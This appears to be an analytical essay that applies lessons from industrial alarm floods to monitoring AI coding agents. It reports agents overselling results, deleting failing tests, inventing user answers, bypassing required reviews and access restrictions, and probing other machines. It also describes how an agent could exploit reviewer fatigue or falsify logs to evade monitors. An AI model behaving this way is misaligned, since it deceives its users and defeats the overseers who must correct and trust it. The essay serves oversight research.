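On average, the ten most frequent alarms on a ship accounted for nearly 39% of the total. In a trial on one cruise ship, engineers worked through the most frequent alarms with the crew and cut the total by almost half over six months. They needed no new technology, and most of the work was replacing faulty sensors, correcting badly installed valves and tuning the existing systems.

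### Ways to reduce a flood

Repairing a bad sensor removes its false alarms without hiding anything. The other common remedies withhold or rearrange alarms, and each can hide a real fault if engineers set it up badly.

A *chattering alarm* switches on and off repeatedly within a short time, usually because a reading hovers around the alarm threshold. A *deadband* stops this by setting a lower threshold for clearing a high alarm than for raising it. In *OperAItor* (2026), which describes language-model agents that help run a chemical process, a high alarm with threshold L and deadband h starts when the reading reaches L and clears only when it drops below L − h.

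Suppose the water tank has a high-level alarm at 1.5 metres with a deadband of 5 centimetres. If waves move the reading back and forth between 1.48 and 1.51 metres, the operator gets one alarm instead of dozens. But the alarm also stays on at 1.47 metres, where the level is acceptable again, and a new rise from there causes no new alarm.

A *delay timer* instead requires the reading to stay beyond the threshold for a set time before the alarm sounds. Suppose the tank's alarm has no deadband, the water stands just below 1.5 metres, and waves push the reading over the threshold for 3 seconds in every 10. Without a timer, the gauge produces 60 alarms in ten minutes, six times the flood threshold, and a five-second timer would prevent all of them.

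Now suppose the outlet clogs completely. Ten litres a minute flow in, and the tank holds 100 litres per metre of depth, so the water rises 10 centimetres a minute. The timer delays the alarm by at least five seconds, and in five seconds the water rises less than a centimetre. If the rim is 10 centimetres above the threshold, the operator still has most of a minute to act. With a 60-second timer, the tank would be overflowing by the time the alarm sounded.

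The five-second timer would also hide a real surge that lasted four seconds. It would not help if the waves kept the reading above the threshold for 7 seconds in every 10, because every wave would outlast the timer. Engineers can handle that case with an off-delay, which clears an alarm only after the reading has been normal for five seconds in a row. The 60 alarms would then merge into a single long alarm.

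*Suppression by plant state* turns off alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's current condition. For example, when staff stop a pump for maintenance, a low-flow alarm is expected, so the control system can suppress it until the pump restarts. The method depends on the control system having correct information about the plant. At Milford Haven, the system had the wrong position for the valve, and a suppression rule based on that position could have silenced a valid alarm.

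Operators can also *shelve* an alarm that bothers them, which hides it for a limited time. The time limit matters because people forget what they have hidden. On one cruise ship that Lloyd's Register observed, the watchkeeper silenced some alarms without acknowledging them. Those alarms then could not sound again, which amounted to shelving them without a time limit.

Another remedy is to group alarms that share a cause. If a pump fails, the flow behind it drops, then the pressure, then perhaps the level in the next tank, and the operator gets four alarms for one fault. A grouped display puts the pump failure at the top and lists the rest below it as consequences. The IChemE Safety Centre notes that plants without clear rules for their alarms often give causes and effects similar priority. Grouping requires engineers to know which alarms each fault sets off, much like the signature table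 for the water tank. It can also hide a second fault. If a pipe burst just after the pump failed, the pressure would drop too, and the display would list that drop as a consequence of the pump failure.

When there are too many alarms, their priorities determine which ones an operator neglects. Engineers usually set an alarm's priority by how serious the consequences would be and how much time the operator has to prevent them. An alarm for a drum that will overflow in ten minutes needs a high priority, while one for a filter that needs cleaning this week needs a low priority. The usual target is for about 5% of alarms to be high priority, 15% medium and 80% low.

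In the Louisiana experiments, alarm priorities worked as intended. As the alarm rate rose, the professionals responded to high- and medium-priority alarms about as quickly as before by spending less time on low-priority ones. Milford Haven had too few low-priority alarms for this to help. If alarms had sounded in proportion to the number configured at each priority, about 239 of the last 275 would have been high priority, compared with about 14 if the plant had met the usual target for the share of high-priority alarms.

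### Recognising a flood from the past

All these remedies reduce or sort the alarms, but the operator still has to find the cause. *Alarm flood classification* is meant to help with this. A program compares the current flood with recorded floods whose causes engineers have already established, and shows the operator the closest match. *Convolutional kernel based classification of industrial alarm floods* justifies automating this because working out the underlying problem by hand can be slow and difficult.

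One widely used way to compare floods is *sequence alignment*, which biologists developed to find similar stretches in strands of DNA. The Smith–Waterman algorithm looks for the stretch in which two sequences agree best. Each pair of matching entries adds to a score, and each mismatch or skipped entry subtracts from it. If *a* and *b* are the two sequences, the best score for a stretch that ends at the *i*-th entry of one and the *j*-th entry of the other is

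H(i, j) = max{ 0, H(i−1, j−1) + s(aᵢ, bⱼ), H(i−1, j) − g, H(i, j−1) − g }

Here s is the score for comparing two entries and g is the penalty for skipping one. The zero lets a match begin anywhere, so the program can recognise a flood even if unrelated alarms came first.

Suppose a match adds 2 points, and a mismatch or a skipped entry subtracts 1. The current flood begins with four alarms: pump trip, low flow, open door, and high temperature. The records contain two earlier floods.

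| Cause of the earlier flood | Order of its alarms | Best score against the current flood |
|---|---|---|
| Failed cooling pump | Pump trip, low flow, high temperature, high pressure | 5 |
| Power dip | Low voltage, pump trip, fan trip, low flow | 3 |

For the failed cooling pump, three alarms match and the program skips the open door, which gives 3 × 2 − 1 = 5. For the power dip, two alarms match and the program skips the fan trip, which gives 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The failed cooling pump is the better match, and the earlier flood suggests that high pressure may come next. The score doesn't prove that the pump failed by itself, because a power dip whose low-voltage alarm went missing could have produced the same four alarms.

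Alignment requires removing chattering alarms first, because they fill a sequence with repetitions. The number of calculations grows with the product of the two sequences' lengths, so comparing two floods of 275 alarms takes about 76,000 steps. A computer does that quickly, but comparing every pair of floods in years of records can take a long time.

The order of alarms can also be misleading. If a fault lowers the flow and raises the temperature at nearly the same moment, which alarm sounds first may be random. *Advances in alarm data analysis with a practical application to online alarm flood classification*, a review by Lucke, Chioua and colleagues, separates methods that use the sequence of alarms from methods that use a time series for each alarm. Unlike a list of starting times, a time series can also show when each alarm turned off.

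In *Online Alarm Flood Classification Using Alarm Coactivations*, Lucke, Chioua and colleagues classify floods in progress by which alarms are active together. Two floods that differ only in whether the low-flow or high-temperature alarm sounds first still look alike by this measure. Early classification matters because the operators at Milford Haven needed a correct diagnosis before the explosion. But early in a flood, few alarms have sounded, so several past floods may fit them equally well.

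A program can express this doubt by listing several possible causes. Manca, Kunze and Fay (2024), in *Addressing Uncertainty in Online Alarm Flood Classification Using Conformal Prediction*, produce such a list with a statistical method called *conformal prediction*. In its basic form, the method measures how badly each past flood with a known cause fits the other floods with the same cause. It then sets a cutoff that, say, 90% of these misfit scores fall below. For a new flood, the program lists every cause for which the flood's misfit score is below the cutoff. As long as new floods come from the same mix of situations as the old ones, the list contains the true cause about 90% of the time. An operator who sees "failed cooling pump or power dip" can then check the voltage.

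That condition fails when a flood has a cause that has never occurred before. A classifier that must choose from known causes will choose a wrong one, and a confident wrong diagnosis could be worse than none. Serious accidents are especially likely to have new causes, since operators who had seen the same sequence before would probably have fixed the fault. The Milford Haven accident combined a lightning storm, a valve with a false reading and a change to the plant, and the plant's records may not have included anything similar.

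*Identification of Industrial Alarm Floods Using Time Series Classification and Novelty Detection* (Manca and Fay, 2022) combines classification with a test for floods that match nothing in the records. The test depends on a threshold for how closely a flood must match past ones. A strict threshold will label many familiar floods as new, leaving the operator without a diagnosis for them, while a loose one will force new floods into old categories. The label "new" also doesn't identify a cause, though it is a reason for the operator to stop relying on precedent.

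### When operators stop believing alarms

Operators learn to ignore alarms that seldom require a response. Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* cites a 1983 study by Kragt and Bonten in which only 7% of alarms led an operator to act, so someone who ignored every alarm would have been right 93% of the time. Many of the other alarms may have correctly reported something that the operator already knew or that needed no response, but they still interrupted the operator.

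On the cruise ship mentioned above, the watchkeeper silenced 34 of the 42 alarms that the observers noticed during a departure, because they were repeating, irrelevant or illogical. The ship's system recorded 106 alarms in that time. The other 64 had coincided with different alarms or had stayed inactive since the watchkeeper silenced them. MarineLink reports that some crews physically bypassed alarm circuits, which leaves them with no alarm in a real emergency.

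Operators can come to distrust alarms even without a flood. On 25 September 1998, explosions at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two people and injured eight. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, reports that operators there had routinely ignored alarms, which came 300 to 400 times a day. That is only two or three every ten minutes, close to what EEMUA's guide calls manageable. So a low alarm rate is not enough if most of the alarms don't matter.

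These cases don't prove that distrust made people miss alarms, because overload, tiredness and poor training could have the same effect. The Louisiana experiments measured how many alarms people could handle, not how their trust changed. To isolate distrust, an experiment would need to hold the number of alarms constant and vary the share that were false. Still, the watchkeeper's reasons for silencing alarms suggest distrust more than overload. The IChemE Safety Centre also warns that operators who get too many alarms in normal operation stop believing them and habitually ignore them.

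People who review alarms about AI agents could form the same habit, since most of those alarms are false when misbehavior is rare. An agent, unlike a storm, could also exploit that habit by triggering a series of harmless alarms before it broke a rule. Reviewers who were used to finding honest mistakes might then dismiss the real violation as another honest mistake.

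## Monitoring coding agents in daily use

The number of alarms that reviewers of AI agents face depends partly on how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. In August 2026, Zhang, of the research organisation Transluce, estimated this rate of misbehavior from about 8,600 coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest Transluce's own. The sessions were real work, so there was no test for the agents to recognise.

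The study measured two behaviors. *Overselling success* means describing the work to the user more favorably than the evidence supports. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests deleted one that kept failing, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and told the user that it had converted the tests. *Monitor evasion* means weakening a check on one's own work without the user's permission, for example by merging code into the main version of a project without the required review.

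### How the judge sorted the sessions

Claude Opus 5, a language model, judged each session using a rubric of definitions, steps and worked examples. To identify overselling, the model listed the agent's claims about its work and looked for the evidence behind each one. A claim counted as overselling if the evidence contradicted it, or if the agent reported that something worked without having checked. A claim didn't count if the agent didn't know enough to report accurately, or if the agent told the user exactly what it hadn't checked.

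For monitor evasion, the judge looks for a check that applied to the work and an act that weakened that check. It then looks for permission, which counts only if the user knew what they were approving. The judge disregards the agent's own opinion that a check was irrelevant. This protects it from accepting the agent's account of what it did, a common weakness of monitors.

The Transluce team had another model, Claude Fable, draft the rubrics from a plain description of each behavior and some annotated transcripts, then rewrote the drafts by hand where necessary. The team tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read cases that the judge had marked as severe, and compared the verdicts with a small set of hand-labelled transcripts. After several rounds of changes, they added a step in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best argument it could that the behavior was absent from each severe case, then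 decided whether the verdict should stand. Most of this work removed false alarms, and only the small hand-labelled set gave the team much chance of finding cases the judge had missed.

*Tough call*, one of two marks the judge could add to a verdict, means that the arguments for and against the behavior are about equally strong, so repeated judgments would go each way about half the time. In one such case, an agent added a link to a website's menu, confirmed that the new version was live, and listed the link as "verified working". It had good reason to believe the link worked, but the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it.

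The judge marks a session as *severe* if the behavior either was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into service. It does not do so if the agent seems to have believed something false, for instance because it misread a test summary. The mark therefore depends partly on telling honest errors from misbehavior.

This exception for honest errors does not cover made-up information. One agent had to interview a user about a design and record the answers, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty replies. After each one, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had made a specific choice. It then saved a list of decisions for other agents to follow. Zhang classes this as severe because an empty reply gives no basis for any particular answer.

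The case is less clear if deliberate misbehavior is defined by the information the agent had. The fault began in a tool, and nothing in the agent's reasoning at the time showed that it recognised the replies as empty. It did not admit to making up the decisions until the user complained. Severity therefore does not establish that a violation was deliberate, and a small violation that an agent knowingly commits may not count as severe.

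### What the rates can and cannot show

| Severe cases | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The near-zero rates suggest that the judge rarely raises false alarms. A rate that rounds to 0.0% means the judge gave at most one severe verdict on monitor evasion in 3,671 sessions, so its false-alarm rate on such sessions is probably no higher than about 0.1%. At that rate, only about five of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion in the public data would be false alarms. The rate could be higher in the public data, however, if those sessions contained more rules for the judge to misinterpret.

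A session with no required checks cannot contain monitor evasion, so the rate also depends on how many rules users set. Almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion came from a single user, possibly because that user's instructions included detailed review rules. Without these cases, the rate would be about 1%. A company with strict rules could therefore record more violations than one with looser rules, even if both used the same agent.

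The study also can't be used to rank models, because each model worked on a different set of tasks and nobody assigned the tasks at random. If one model had done most of the work for the user with the detailed rules, it would look worse than a model that mostly worked on projects without such rules. A fair comparison would require replaying the same tasks with every model.

Many of the severe cases of monitor evasion looked like overeagerness. Agents often reasoned that skipping a check was "pragmatic", especially for a small change. One agent noted that the user had explicitly asked for a certain workflow and that it should respect this, then decided that the fix was small enough to build directly. That comes close to deliberate misbehavior, since the agent acknowledged the instruction and then broke it. In other cases, agents frequently claimed that a failing test had nothing to do with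 their changes. They seldom checked, and it was often impossible to tell from the transcript alone whether they were right.

The judge also had more trouble with omissions than with false statements. To catch an agent that called its work ready without starting a required review, the judge has to read the whole transcript and notice that the review is missing. The team decided not to measure laziness for a similar reason. They saw agents that appeared to avoid a task but could rarely prove it.

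### OpenAI's layers of monitoring

OpenAI expanded monitoring of its own agents in 2026. In March, its system reviewed coding sessions after they ended and passed suspicious ones to people. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes a monitor that can act during a session. OpenAI introduced the monitor after pausing internal access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods, because the model had behaved in ways earlier tests had not revealed.

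In one incident, the user had told this model to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, and the model did that. Following the wrong one of two conflicting instructions could be an honest mistake. But the model also spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, which is harder to explain as confusion. Earlier models had given up on the submission when they met the same restrictions, so their transcripts would have shown only an unfinished task.

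The new monitor reads the whole run so far, because a series of steps can lead to an unacceptable result even if each step looks acceptable. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. The user is often the best person to identify the cause, since they know what they meant and approved. Asking the user would settle the case of the manager's lost confirmation in minutes. The drawback is that pauses interrupt the user's work. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to stop fewer sessions where the agent did nothing wrong.

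To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low severity. In one missed case, the model found that all its commands were hanging and tried to stop every process it had permission to stop. In another, it explored other machines without a good reason and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees. The first looks like a clumsy repair, and the second could be overreach or confusion. The low severity ratings don't show whether either action was deliberate.

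OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. When it trained the model to remember them better, the model followed them for longer. This suggests that forgetting caused some of the violations, which would make them capability failures.

By October, the system had four automated layers, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Layer 0 is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, Layer 2 is an investigative agent, and Layer 3 is an automated investigation. Human responders come last and are meant to intervene before an incident escalates.

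This order makes sense if the early layers detect problems and the later ones isolate their causes. A probe takes little extra compute because the network has already computed the activations, but its score doesn't identify a cause, just as the distance score for customer-service agents didn't. A model that reads the transcript can find a misread date. An agent that investigates could, in principle, look beyond the transcript and compare the database's clock with another one.

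Such checks are too expensive to run on everything. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring raises computing costs by about 20%.

OpenAI tests the layers on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has testers try to defeat the system. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring internal use among its ways of measuring alignment, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. To measure alignment, a monitor only has to estimate how common a behavior is, which Hall and Thompson consider more realistic than catching every case.

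### How many bad runs reach a person

When several layers filter the alarms, one layer's catch rate can be misleading. In an invented example, a company has 100,000 runs a day, and 100 of them contain deliberate misbehavior.

| Stage | Share of bad runs it passes on | Share of innocent runs it passes on | Bad runs left | Innocent runs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 100 | 99,900 |
| Probe | 95% | 5% | 95 | 4,995 |
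| Reviewing model | 85% | 10% | 81 | 500 |
| Investigating agent | 85% | 10% | 69 | 50 |
| Human reviewer | 90% | 2% | 62 | 1 |

With the filtering, people read 119 runs a day instead of 5,090, and more than half of those 119 are bad. But if the company published only the probe's catch rate of 95%, outsiders wouldn't know that 38 of the 100 bad runs led to no response.

GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, criticises companies' published monitoring figures in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. An offline monitor reviews an agent's actions after the agent has taken them. Companies test such monitors with *synthetic attacks*, transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harm that a misaligned agent might do. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged these transcripts, but not how many passed the later filters and reached a person. OpenAI reported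 that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged on their own. GovAI objects that this proves little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

GovAI recommends that companies publish what share of their agents' output they monitor, what share of synthetic attacks reaches human reviewers, and what share of those the reviewers escalate. It also recommends that companies report how long detection takes and make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. OpenAI's tests with recorded incidents may help make the attacks more realistic.

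All five recommendations concern attacks that a company might miss. To judge whether reviewers can tell deliberate misbehavior from honest errors, outsiders would also need to know how often innocent runs reach the reviewers and what happens to them. A company could measure this by mixing synthetic honest errors with the synthetic attacks. If reviewers escalated 90% of both, they would be recognising damage but not whether it was deliberate.

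### A search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for attacks on outsiders in its old transcripts shows how hard it is to find rare events, even with a very accurate filter. Its earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests but missed a group in which Claude had also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in the missed transcripts. A better judge could not have prevented this miss, because the search never gave it those transcripts. GovAI's recommendation about the share of output that companies monitor addresses the same problem.

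Anthropic then searched far more widely. It first scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review every flagged transcript.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts searched | 481 million | |
| Flagged for a second stage | 9.2 million | 1.9% |
| Incidents found | 4, involving 7 runs | About 1 run in 1.3 million |

The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. If the second stage had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, fifty times lower than the 5% at which METR compared its monitors, it would still send about 9,200 innocent transcripts to human reviewers. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 38 working weeks to read them, and fewer than one in a thousand would contain an attack. Limiting false alarms to 100 would require a rate of about one in 92,000. METR's labelled set has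 only 10,919 transcripts, too few to measure a rate that low.

One way to reduce false alarms is to narrow the search. The first scan checked only whether the agent could have reached the internet. An agent without a connection can't attack an outsider's server, so Anthropic lost little in the search for such attacks by setting aside the other 472 million transcripts. If all the transcripts had gone to the second stage, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have produced about 481,000 false alarms. But the same scan wouldn't help find an agent that deleted its own company's records.

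The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it misses few incidents. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all four. Anthropic also knew about them when it designed the search, so they may have been easier to find than an unknown incident of a different kind.

### Separate scores for overreach and deception

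A reviewer who confirms a violation must still decide how serious it is. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, and scores each on two scales. The *overreach* scale rates how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and the *deception* scale rates what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions.

Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would be needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers conduct within the task's bounds, and the highest covers resistance to an active investigation or shutdown. A language model then ranks the cases within each tier. For overreach, it estimates how hard the same thing would have been for a human to do, and for deception, how hard the act would have been to detect reliably.

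A single score might rate overreach and deception as equally bad, but they need different remedies. Suppose the archive agent knowingly deletes the 400 live records and reports exactly what it did. This is overreach without deception, and narrower permissions would have prevented it. If the agent instead deletes nothing but claims to have finished the job, it has deceived the user, and comparing its report with the database would have exposed the false claim.

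Rating concealment and overreach on separate scales helps an investigator judge what the agent knew, because concealment is stronger evidence of deliberate misbehavior than the size of the overreach. METR found elements of both concealment and overreach in 25 of the 44 incidents. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

The scales alone cannot distinguish honest errors from deliberate misbehavior, because METR included only cases it already considered deliberate. The list also does not show how common such cases are. It contains 18 incidents from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and two that companies shared anonymously. METR chose its 18 from more than 100 cheating solutions because they were interesting. Of the public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's reports and three from OpenAI's. This difference reflects how much each company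 published at least as much as how its agents behaved.

No agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But METR first compiled the list for a report covering February and March 2026, before the attacks on Hugging Face. In those attacks, some agents developed ways to falsify a record of their commands.

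### Which remedies for alarm floods suit AI agents

Grouping alarms by cause should work well for agents. One broken tool led to all 16 invented answers in the interview session, and a reviewer who saw them together could have the tool repaired at once. A company could group alarms by the tool, instruction or task that the runs share. As in a refinery, though, a group can hide an alarm with a different cause. If a fast clock led 50 runs to delete live records, one of those agents might have noticed the error and deleted the records anyway. A program could search each group for runs whose reasoning or actions differ from the rest and show those to the reviewer separately.

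Ranking alarms by their consequences also carries over, with one change. A plant operator can rank a small leak low, but a small violation by an agent that knew the rule may deserve more attention than its damage suggests, since the same agent could break a more important rule later. Transluce's severe mark applies to flagrant conduct even when it does little harm, and METR's deception scale could serve the same purpose. The time left to act matters too, so an alarm about an agent still running should usually come before one about a finished run.

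A limit on alarms per reviewer is just as necessary for agents, but one alarm every ten minutes may be too many because some transcripts take far longer to understand than a pressure reading. The attacks on Hugging Face left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help analyse the evidence.

Suppose a company has 10,000 coding sessions a day and three reviewers who can each review 20 flagged sessions. Together they can review 60 sessions, or 0.6% of the total. If 1.9% of the sessions contain severe monitor evasion, as in the public data, there are 190 such cases a day. Even with a perfect monitor, the reviewers would leave 130 of them unread. The company would have to add reviewers, automate part of the investigation or remove common causes. It should also reserve a few of the 60 reviews for sessions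 picked at random, because otherwise nobody would read the sessions that the monitor scores as harmless, and the company wouldn't find out what the monitor missed.

Suppressing alarms according to the state of the plant is riskier. A company might reasonably silence hacking alarms while an agent takes part in a hacking exercise, but it would need to check the network connection itself. In Anthropic's incidents, the instructions wrongly stated that the exercise had no internet access, and Mythos 5 repeated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. A rule that relied on either statement would have silenced valid alarms, much as a rule based on the wrong valve position could have done at Milford Haven.

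Suppressing repeated alarms could do the most harm. When an alarm in an industrial plant chatters, or switches on and off rapidly, the repeats usually add no information, but repeated minor alarms about an agent may be the only sign that it has a consistent aim. Suppose an agent normally overstates its results in 1% of runs, but does so in 20 of 500 runs on tasks where a high score brings it more work. At its normal rate, the agent would do this about five times in 500 runs, and 20 or more cases would occur by chance in fewer than one in a million such sets. A display limited to the first alarm of each kind would show this pattern as a single minor incident.

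A broken test tool could also lead the agent to report false successes 20 times, so the repetition would not prove that the agent was pursuing an aim. A safer design would merge the repeats into one entry, keep the count and every transcript, and raise the entry's priority as the count grows. An investigator could then check whether the false reports also occur where they bring the agent no benefit, as we would expect if a broken tool were the cause.
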